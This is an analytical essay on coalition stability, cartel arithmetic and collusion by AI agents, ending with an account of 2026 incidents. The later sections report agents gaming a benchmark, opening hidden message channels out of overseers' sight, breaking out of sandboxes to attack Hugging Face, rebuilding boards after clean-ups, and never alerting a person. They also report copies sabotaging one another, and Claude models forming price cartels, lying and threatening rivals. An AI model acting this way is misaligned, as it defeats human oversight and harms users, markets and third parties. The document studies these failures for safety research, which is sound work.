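In 1959, Robert Aumann proposed the strong Nash equilibrium, an agreement that no coalition of any size can improve on for its own members. Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain that this test is too strict because it can reject an agreement over a joint deviation that some of the deviators would then abandon. A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only self-enforcing deviations. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group of the deviators can gain by making a further self-enforcing deviation.

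In Halpern's game, neither A nor B gains by switching back after their joint move, so their deviation is self-enforcing and the original equilibrium is not coalition-proof. When A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5, A and B can gain at first by removing C, but B would then remove A, so their deviation is not self-enforcing and poses no credible threat to the group of three.

Coalition-proofness covers betrayal by a smaller group within the deviating coalition, but not by a member who leaves with an outsider. In the majority vote, C breaks up the pair of A and B by offering A 60 units. The definition doesn't cover this offer because C was not part of the pair. This omission matters less when a coalition eliminates its victims, since an agent that has lost all its power has nothing to offer, but more in an open market of AI agents, where an excluded agent can keep looking for partners.

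### When weaker states protect one another

In a similar theory from international relations, states protect a weak neighbour because they may need it later. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assume that national leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. Before fighting or joining an alliance, these leaders consider the contests that would follow.

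In their book on the balance of power, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish two forms of stability. A system is stable if no state faces the loss of its sovereignty. Resource stability is stricter, because it requires that wealth and power shift only when some economies outperform others.

A simple case shows how a weak state can survive. Suppose A, B and C hold 120, 100 and 80 units of resources, and the side with more resources wins. A and B could conquer C and divide its 80 units. Unless they ended up with exactly 150 each, one could then conquer the other. B therefore has a selfish reason to keep C alive, since C's resources would help B resist A.

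C can also protect itself by giving 30 units to A. A then has 150, exactly half of the total, while B has 100 and C has 50. B and C together can match A but not defeat it. A could conquer either of them with the other's help, but whichever state helped would be next. All three survive, although C has given up more than a third of its resources. The balance is delicate, because one more unit would let A defeat B and C together.

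Weak states get this protection only if another state needs them as allies. Suppose four states hold 100, 90, 80 and 30 units. Any two of the three larger states can beat the other two combined, so the smallest state can never turn a losing side into a winning one. The larger states can divide its territory without losing a useful ally. A small AI developer could be in this position even if its larger rivals balanced one another perfectly.

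Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, model the conflict without any outside mechanism to enforce agreements, and conclude that anarchy is stable in at least one world, "albeit an abstract one". Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, finds that systems of two to five actors can be stable even when one actor's gain is always another's loss. This is compatible with the empty core of the majority vote, which also divides a fixed total. A division is outside the core if any coalition could do better by leaving it, but a state that looks ahead will reject a better offer that leads to its own destruction. A system can also keep all its members while their shares change.

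Stable divisions of resources seem scarce when power is the only constraint. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2019) studies contests in which a more powerful coalition can take what a weaker one holds. With three agents that contribute unequally to a coalition's power, the core, which is the set of divisions that no coalition can profitably overturn, contains at most six divisions. Such contests can have stable divisions, but one that people chose for its fairness is unlikely to be among them.

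### Why commitment is the weak point

A coalition partner strong enough to help win a fight is often strong enough to turn on its ally afterwards. Before the fight, the strong partner needs its ally and has good reason to promise it a fair share. After they win, it no longer needs the ally, and the promise holds only as far as someone can enforce it. Economists and political scientists call this the commitment problem. It is one reason Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubted that a weaker AI system could secure peace by making concessions to the leader.

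A weaker partner would be less dangerous but also less useful. In the example with four agents, A can help defeat D only if B and C both join, and each is stronger than A. After the victory, A's safety depends on B's fear of C. If B and C found a way to trust each other, they could immediately remove A and divide its share.

Some models assume away the commitment problem. In *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a coalition that has signed an agreement acts as a single rational player and maximises its members' joint payoff. It sets each member's share of the gains at signing and never changes it. The paper acknowledges that such a coalition has "no internal politics", and says that letting members renegotiate their shares would probably change its results on whether full cooperation occurs substantially. The assumption of binding commitment suits companies with enforceable contracts better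 than it suits rival states or AI agents whose owners no court can identify.

### What may be different for AI agents

The elimination model treats power as fixed, but an AI agent might gain power by acquiring more computers or a better model, or by seizing a defeated rival's resources. After A, B and C remove D, the group is stable only while C's power stays at or below 7, the combined power of A and B. If C took more than six of D's ten units and A and B shared the rest, C could remove them both. A and B therefore have less reason to attack D if they expect C to take most of D's resources. If they fail to foresee this, they will join C in defending against D and then be captured by C.

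Growth can also remove the distrust that holds a group together. Suppose A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. A normally refuses to help B remove C because B would then remove A. But if everyone learns that C will soon grow to 8, more than A and B combined, A can expect to lose its place whether or not it helps B. A then no longer has that reason to refuse, and B has a strong reason to attack before C grows. On balance, unequal growth makes decentralised systems less stable.

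The effect of hidden power is less clear. Suppose A, B, C and D currently share resources in proportion to their apparent powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, but C may secretly have a power of 8. By helping to remove D, A raises its share from 14% to 25% if C is honest, but loses everything if C is hiding its power. An agent that cares only about its average share would join if it thought the chance of deception was below about 45%, while one that put survival first would join only if it thought the chance was much lower.

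Uncertainty discourages cautious agents from joining coalitions, whether to take over or to stop somebody else from doing so. Overconfident agents may join anyway and end up helping a partner that is stronger than it looked. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting what AI systems know about each other's capabilities, which might prevent some attacks but would also make a joint defence harder to organise.

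Binding promises would make individual coalitions more durable but could make the whole system less stable. Suppose agents A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and A and B can bind themselves not to betray each other, perhaps because each can read the other's code. They can then safely remove C, which raises A's share from 25% to 43% and B's from 33% to 57%. Without binding promises, the risk of betrayal would have kept all three agents in place.

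The same ability to make binding promises could protect everyone if all three agents committed to reject any takeover. They would have to commit before any two of them made a private deal, since every pair could gain by excluding the third. The timing matters less if promises can bind only some participants, such as agents built by the same company. Those agents could form a lasting coalition while everyone else still had reason to distrust their own partners.

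Agents with the same goal may not need promises. The models assume that each member wants a larger share for itself, so B removes A as soon as it can. If A and B were copies that cared only about a common goal, B would gain nothing by removing A. They would in effect be one participant with a power of 7, which is enough to remove C, though an observer would still count three agents.

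## Why collusion pays and what keeps it going

Agents that cannot make binding promises may still keep an agreement if they expect to deal with one another again. A seller that breaks a price agreement gains now but loses the other sellers' cooperation later. Economists have worked out when that loss is large enough to keep firms in a cartel, and the same reasoning applies to AI agents that set prices.

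### The condition for a stable cartel

Suppose n sellers offer identical products and buyers always choose the cheapest. If the sellers compete, they undercut one another until nobody makes a profit. If they all charge what a monopolist would, they earn a total profit of P per round, or P/n each. A seller that secretly charges slightly less attracts every buyer and takes nearly all of P for one round. The others then punish it by competing forever, so it earns nothing more.

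Let d be the weight that a seller puts on profit in the next round compared with profit now. It is below one because sellers prefer to have money sooner and because the market may not last. A seller that keeps to the agreement for ever receives

P/n × (1 + d + d<sup>2</sup> + …) = P / (n(1 − d)).

Cheating brings in P. The cartel is stable if keeping to the agreement is worth at least as much, which simplifies to

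d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With two sellers, d must be at least 0.5, and with twenty, at least 0.95. The minimum rises because each new member reduces the other members' shares of the cartel's profit but leaves the reward for cheating unchanged.

These thresholds are easier to meet when rounds are short. Sellers who discount the future at 5% a year could sustain a cartel of up to 21 members if they set prices yearly and up to 246 if they set them monthly. A risk that the market will end limits cartel size more. If that risk is 10% in each round, d cannot exceed 0.9 and the cartel can have at most ten members.

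Punishment can be temporary. With two sellers, two rounds are enough if d is at least 0.62. Twenty sellers would need at least 20 rounds, because a seller gains nineteen-twentieths of P by cheating and loses only one-twentieth of P in each round of punishment.

### Detection and price wars

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel's main problem is detecting secret price cuts. Its members often have to infer cheating from a loss of customers, which is difficult when customers also leave for other reasons. Cheating is easier to detect when buyers publish the prices they are offered, as governments do when they open sealed bids in public.

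If cheating goes unseen for k rounds, the cheater collects P in each of them before the punishment starts. The condition becomes

d<sup>k</sup> ≥ 1 − 1/n, or d ≥ (1 − 1/n)<sup>1/k</sup>.

With two sellers and five unseen rounds, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.87:

| Sellers | Unseen for 1 round | Unseen for 5 rounds | Unseen for 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.871 | 0.966 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
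| 20 | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.997 |

The term d<sup>k</sup> is the weight a seller puts on profit at the time punishment would begin. Software that changes prices every second therefore does little to sustain a cartel whose members take a year to detect cheating.

In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter studied sellers who can see the market price but not how much their rivals sell. When the price falls, they can't tell whether someone has cheated or demand is weak. If they never responded, cheating would go unpunished, so they have to start a price war whenever the price falls far enough, even if no one has cheated.

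In a simplified version, suppose two sellers have a d of 0.9, and in each round there is a 10% chance that no buyers appear. A seller with no sales can't tell whether its rival has undercut it. One round of price war after each such event is too short to deter cheating, but two rounds are enough. The sellers then spend a sixth of their time in price wars, although neither ever cheats. If buyers failed to appear in half of all rounds or more, no punishment would be long enough. An outsider who sees a price war therefore can't conclude that the cartel has collapsed, because price wars may be what sustains the cartel.

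### The same arithmetic for lawful cooperation

Let C be what a participant receives in each round from cooperating, H what it receives from cheating once, and L what it receives in each round of punishment. With permanent punishment that starts in the next round, cooperation lasts if

d ≥ (H − C) / (H − L).

This also applies to villages that share a fishery and to AI developers that agree to warn each other about security flaws. Measures that break up cartels by making participants' actions harder to observe can therefore weaken useful agreements too. Fines are more selective because a court can impose them on price-fixing alone.

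Repetition gives much less protection against capture. The condition depends on the victims still being able to punish the cheater, but a participant that has permanently seized control faces no punishment. In the formula, L is then as high as H, and no value of d is enough.

### Tacit, explicit and hidden collusion

In tacit collusion, participants keep prices high without communicating, because each expects the others to respond to a cut. In an explicit agreement, they tell one another what they will do, which makes it easier to choose a price, divide customers and explain a fall in sales that might look like cheating. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) notes that competition law generally applies to collusion only when there is an agreement, so it may not cover pricing programs that collude tacitly.

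Hidden messages let participants make an explicit agreement while appearing to an overseer to act independently. Participants can then detect cheating and settle disputes as quickly as if they had talked openly. OpenAI's agents have already communicated through channels the company did not intend, during their 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Pricing by learning algorithms and language models

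The best-known early experiment on tacit collusion by AI used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each one in each situation. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had such programs set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. The programs could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other punished it, and both then returned to the high price.

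Later researchers disputed what this meant. Lee's review of the debate cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues showing that apparent collusion can arise because programs haven't explored enough alternatives. Asker and colleagues found that prices may be competitive if a program also learns from what other prices would have earned. Q-learning also needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit a program that uses it, so few firms had reason to adopt it.

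Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each round, an agent received the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. Neither agent was told how demand worked or that its competitor was a program.

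Fish and colleagues told every agent to maximise long-run profit, and ran the market 21 times with each of two further instructions. One repeated the importance of profit, and the other stated that a seller with a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level in both cases, but the profit instruction led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. The agents given the profit instruction already had the information in the other one, since they answered in all 20 tests that lower prices sell more. A firm could therefore unintentionally raise prices by choosing one harmless-looking sentence over another.

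Fish and colleagues later tried an instruction to prefer earlier profits and a newer model, GPT-5.2. These are averages over the last 50 rounds:

| Market | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, also told to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, told again to focus on profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
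| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits had almost no effect on prices, though it should have made them more likely to cheat if they were following the cartel condition. Agents given this instruction also wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because mentioning the future drew their attention to it. GPT-5.2 obtained about 43% of the possible gain over competition, so two years of progress had not removed the tendency to collude.

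Fish and colleagues tested whether agents' plans to avoid price wars affected prices. They returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Across 3,024 tests, prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by almost the same amount. Both replacements also erased the agent's other notes, but this can't explain why they moved prices in opposite directions.

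The evidence that agents punished each other is weaker. When a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, agents with the profit instruction cut theirs by about 1 cent in the next round. The estimates imply that they would eventually cut by only about 2 cents even if the competitor's cut were permanent. This is much milder than the punishment in the cartel model, so the agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war that was unlikely to happen.

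Language models can also collude by dividing a market between them. Agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) did this, again without communicating, when they chose how much of several products to sell. Lee describes each firm as withdrawing from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Some specialisation of this kind would also happen under competition, so market division is harder to recognise than a high price.

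### Markets with several different models

All the sellers in these experiments used the same model. Lee built a market with four sellers and used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning set as low as possible. The sellers could see one another's prices but couldn't communicate. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 rounds. In the results below, a gain of 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits, and a run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing by the end:

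| Models | Average price | Share of possible gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The GPT sellers' prices usually drifted well above the monopoly price, and the sellers lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have by competing. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, the opening price, which also hurt the sellers. High prices are therefore not enough to show that agents have colluded successfully.

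The products in this market differ, so a seller that cuts its price attracts only some of its rivals' customers. A cheater does best by charging about 1.60, which raises its profit from 0.201 to 0.355. If the others respond by competing forever, its profit falls to 0.082 a round. The general condition gives a threshold of about 0.56, compared with 0.75 for four sellers of identical products. Product differences make cheating less tempting but also make the punishment milder.

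However, Lee's agents rarely carried out the punishment. When a rival newly undercut them after round 30, Gemini sellers immediately cut their own prices in only 22% of cases, and Claude sellers in only 18%. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged about 6 cents less and obtained 87% of the possible gain, compared with 59% for Gemini. A high price that a rival can undercut without reprisal can last for the whole simulation only because no agent tries hard enough to exploit it, so it is not stable.

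Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. Markets with Gemini settled at higher prices because Gemini always opened at 3.00 and soon stopped cutting its price. The market with one of each model was close to competitive, but it included GPT, whose presence kept most markets from settling, so it is hard to tell whether the variety of models or GPT's erratic behaviour was responsible. After Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures, none differed significantly from its component markets on the main test, although the market with one of each model did on a second test. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), discussed by Lee, also found that pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs running the same model.

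### Colosseum and collusion within teams

Sellers collude by cooperating when they are supposed to compete, but in a team that is supposed to cooperate, collusion means that some members serve their own group at the team's expense. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested for collusion within teams, using 19 models on tasks such as transferring hospital patients, assigning software work and scheduling meetings.

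Nakamura and colleagues gave two members of each team a private channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. They gave the pair ordinary instructions in one version and told it to maximise its own joint reward in another.

The study measured collusion in two ways. The first used regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by acting differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if its average regret was lower than the rest of the team's. For the second, a language model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

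| Change after adding a private channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models (57.89%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| The collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 (10.53%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |

Nakamura and colleagues describe the first column as evidence that most models tend to collude without prompting. The 11 models don't support so strong a claim. If the private channel had no effect, random variation would still raise the pair's advantage in about half of the models, and in 11 or more of the 19 about a third of the time. It would do so in 15 or more only about 1% of the time, so the result for instructed pairs is much more convincing.

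The private channel also let the pair communicate more, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy. Two agents that talk more may simply coordinate their work better. In one pair with ordinary instructions, an agent claimed a high-priority task that suited its skills and suggested that its partner take another so that they didn't duplicate work.

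The experiment gives better evidence about when deliberate collusion succeeds. Some agents planned to collude but then chose actions that didn't help them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than groups of ordinary departments, which had fewer useful actions. Some attempts to influence the rest of the team backfired because the colluders all pursued the same attractive task and got in each other's way. A coalition's power therefore depended on its members' positions and coordination as well as their willingness to collude.

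### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, allows agents to agree on prices openly. According to the news site Futurism, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location as its competitors and tries to make as much money as it can. In a contest that the magazine Inc. described, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised what it called a "price cartel" with rival agents. Its rivals in the contest were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an earlier version of Claude.

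Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic traced the behaviour to two kinds of training. One taught business skills and the other taught Claude to resist adversarial agents. Claude had also lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson writes that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left the training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

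Anthropic removed training meant to help its model do well in business and training meant to help it protect itself from other agents. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, although less than earlier versions had. The removed training may therefore explain only part of the behaviour, and because Anthropic removed both kinds at once, it is unclear which mattered more. The decrease is still useful evidence that developers can unintentionally teach collusion while training an agent for either purpose.

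The improvement did not carry over to a later model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

The agreements did not always hold. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which three agents ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. The cartel model predicts such defection when agents don't expect enough punishment. Sol lost nothing by proposing the minimum price, and it stood to win customers from any rival that kept to it.

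### From small markets to large populations

The pricing experiments with language models had two to four sellers, and in Fish's and Lee's markets every seller saw all the prices after each round. A large open population of agents would usually make collusion harder. Each colluding seller's share of the profit would be smaller, and some sales would be at privately negotiated prices. High prices would also attract new sellers, which none of these simulations allowed. A newcomer could charge slightly less than the others and earn more, as Lee's DeepSeek sellers did.

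But a large population may contain many small markets. Lee reports a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. It found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not after only one had. Germany had thousands of stations, but each driver could choose between only a few. Similarly, a network with hundreds of participants may have only a few whose votes affect the outcome. In Bittensor, where a few wallets held most of the stake in many subnets, n in the cartel condition could be much smaller than the number of participants.

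Widespread use of one model could also make tacit collusion easier. Every Claude seller in Lee's experiment opened at exactly 2.50, and every Gemini seller at exactly 3.00. Agents that independently make the same choice don't need to search for a common price, however many of them there are. They would still have to resist undercutting it, and they might all choose a price so high that it reduces their own profits.

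The effect of greater capability is harder to predict. Lee's cheap models did not take some profitable opportunities to undercut their rivals. Better agents might take them and break the cartel, but they might also detect cheating sooner and punish it more consistently. The results apply most directly to small local markets, especially if the sellers share a model or can talk to one another. They give little reason to expect a single price cartel across a large and varied population whose members can enter freely and hide their prices.

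## How AI agents have coordinated without permission

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing cooperated for days, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Members of a cartel cooperate because they expect to deal with one another again, but each of these agents would shut down at the end of its own task and so had little to gain from future dealings.

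Two detailed accounts appeared that August. OpenAI published a technical report on its own investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their outside review for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Tens of thousands of agents ran at once, each in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access. They all fetched software packages from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

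| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the store asking others for a file |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to agents using the store as a message board, and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the store, and OpenAI replaces it, which erases the messages |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests start another board |
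| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more join |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, links its agents to the attack and stops the tests |

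The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours of starting the new board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. Many agents had both motives. An automated classification of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' records.

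OpenAI had not switched on any scorer like the one the agents expected, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

### How the group formed

Most agents came to the board because they were stuck. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. In OpenAI's own tests, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents allowed more reasoning also joined more often, presumably because they had more time to look around after the intended method failed.

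The agent that founded the main board had noticed traces of other agents in the package store, and when it concluded that its task was impossible, it left a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The messages were strings of abbreviations with almost no context, but newcomers usually understood them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that newcomers could do this because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Copies can also act alike in other settings. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started a software project together independently chose the same name for their version of the code.

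Training had also prepared the agents to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among themselves through an official tool, but in rare cases during training they had used improvised channels instead. Some of these attempts earned rewards, which reinforced the habit. In one of the training runs used to produce the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply. Models without this training might form a group less easily.

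Once the board existed, agents may have imitated one another, though the evidence for this is weaker than one agent's reasoning suggests. That agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined the attack, but participation rose from about 20% only after one agent showed that it could extract data from Hugging Face. Hundreds of similar agents could each have drawn the same conclusion from that news without imitating one another. In the sample of 100, only 25 were following an assignment and only 21 mentioned helping their peers.

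### Leaders and the division of labour

Agents became leaders without anyone appointing them. The most active early coordinator, PHASEONE[big], had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger remaining budget, so the founder shared its notes and let PHASEONE[big] take over the research. PHASEONE[big] then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

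One coordinator's share of assignments fell from roughly 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July, as other coordinators became prominent in the attack. One of these had been the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Agents seem to have become leaders because they had time, information or a recent success, and their influence could fade within days.

The agents also developed rules for working together. They used HOLD and VETO to ask others to wait or stop, and assigned owners to shared resources. When one owner disappeared, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over. The owner thanked it on returning. The rules often worked less well. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead.

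After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 had set up signatures by the end of 13 July. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent was honest or had only one identity.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding in this group, although in Hausken's models of conflict each member would prefer to let the others fight. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the test worked. Recruiters sometimes pressed agents to do this by arguing that those agents had already spoiled their chances.

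Repeated dealing can't explain this coordination, because an agent stops running once it submits its answer. The need for patience and punishment limits the size of a cartel, but a coalition whose members readily help one another needs neither. That readiness would also make the coalition vulnerable to any participant that joined under false pretences.

It is less clear how much the agents gained from working together. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent probably would not have. Anthropic compared 45 coordinating agents with independent ones in a search for software flaws. The coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the coordinating agents also used about four times as much computation and searched more widely. In the code that both had searched, the results were similar for the amount of computation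 used. Anderson argues that coordination would help more in a real attack, where speed matters and agents can use each other's discoveries to decide where to look.

### Agents that objected

At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. Most agents that expressed ethical doubts carried on with little change.

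One objection did work. An agent that had gained access to an email account asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. The objector was probably taking part in the attack too, and its veto blocked only that tactic.

No agent tried to alert a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as a proper authority. The attack wound down for unrelated reasons, when most of the agents stopped running and Hugging Face cut off the others. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many stopped together.

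### How far the evidence goes

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running "under reduced safeguards". OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure what the models could do. In preliminary tests after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product cut the rate of break-ins by more than 99%. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often OpenAI's released products would behave this way. But those instructions might have less effect on an agent that had just found hundreds of others ignoring them.

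The 90% that joined the attack is a share only of the agents already on the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the board. Most of those that found it were already looking for ways to cheat, which Anderson thinks may have made them easier to influence. An ordinary population of agents might have contained more objectors.

OpenAI also chose the dates that the outside review could cover and had the right to redact non-public information. The reviewers spent six days at its offices, and their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them. Some agents had also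 altered small parts of their own records.

The attack certainly happened. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and the two companies found matching stolen credentials. Claims about why the agents acted and how well they coordinated are much less certain.

### Message boards that survived clean-ups

When OpenAI replaced the package store on 6 July, it erased the first board, but agents had built another by 8 July using a different method. The research model had trained while the first board was in use, so it may have retained the idea after the messages were gone. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping a group of agents may therefore achieve little if its records survive or its successors have learned to rebuild it.

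OpenAI could reverse whatever control the agents gained, so the episode fell short of capture. On 20 July, OpenAI closed 311 areas of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It later withdrew the research model.

OpenAI agents also used a public website, which OpenAI did not control, as a message board. Reuters reported that researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Fortune (2026) reports that the site was largely dormant and that the agents used it for about two months. When a volunteer moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups and directed one another to other locations, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Agents Break Out of Testing and Hijack German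 Wiki*.

OpenAI at first said it could not respond to a report it had not seen, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks*. It later acknowledged the episode but classed it as misalignment, meaning that the models had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. By contrast, it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it within a day. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* quotes the company as saying that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand".

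Outsiders discovered the wiki activity in late August, months after it began. Reuters then reported unauthorised communication on at least ten more sites. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

The behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's models. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported on cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anderson's summary of the findings, copies of the model coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. During the tests, Mythos 5 also pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

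A new run normally starts without memory of earlier ones, so anything agents leave in a public place can link groups that never run at the same time. Anderson considers this case less serious than the Hugging Face attack. He suspects Anthropic also trains its models to work as teams under a coordinating agent, but this is unconfirmed.

### Copies with conflicting goals

Agents running on the same model don't necessarily cooperate. Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model access to the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model it tested, and each run lasted four hours.

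The copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's processes, disabled accounts and disguised their own programs to avoid retaliation. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent locking out the rest or with no settlement. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, although it and the similar Mythos Preview often locked out the other agents first.

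In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an agent that locks out its rivals before they respond has won the race. But the later truces show that an early winner may give up its advantage. In some truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide. In several others, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which version of the program ran best. One privately favoured tests that would suit its own language while appearing neutral. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

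Copies of the same model can fight when their instructions conflict, while the agents on OpenAI's board cooperated because a general way to cheat would have helped them all. Knowing which model a thousand copies run on is therefore not enough to tell whether they will act as one participant or as many. The experiment used only Anthropic's models on a single kind of task designed to produce conflict, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often such conflicts would occur or end peacefully elsewhere.

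### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

Anderson argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the individual agents that form them. He gives three reasons:

- **Formation.** An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources and is more likely to get stuck alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. As models improve, modest goals will cause fewer agents to get stuck.
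- **Drift.** If members of a group occasionally acquire new goals, those with ambitious ones have more reason to seek influence over the others, which helps their goals to spread.
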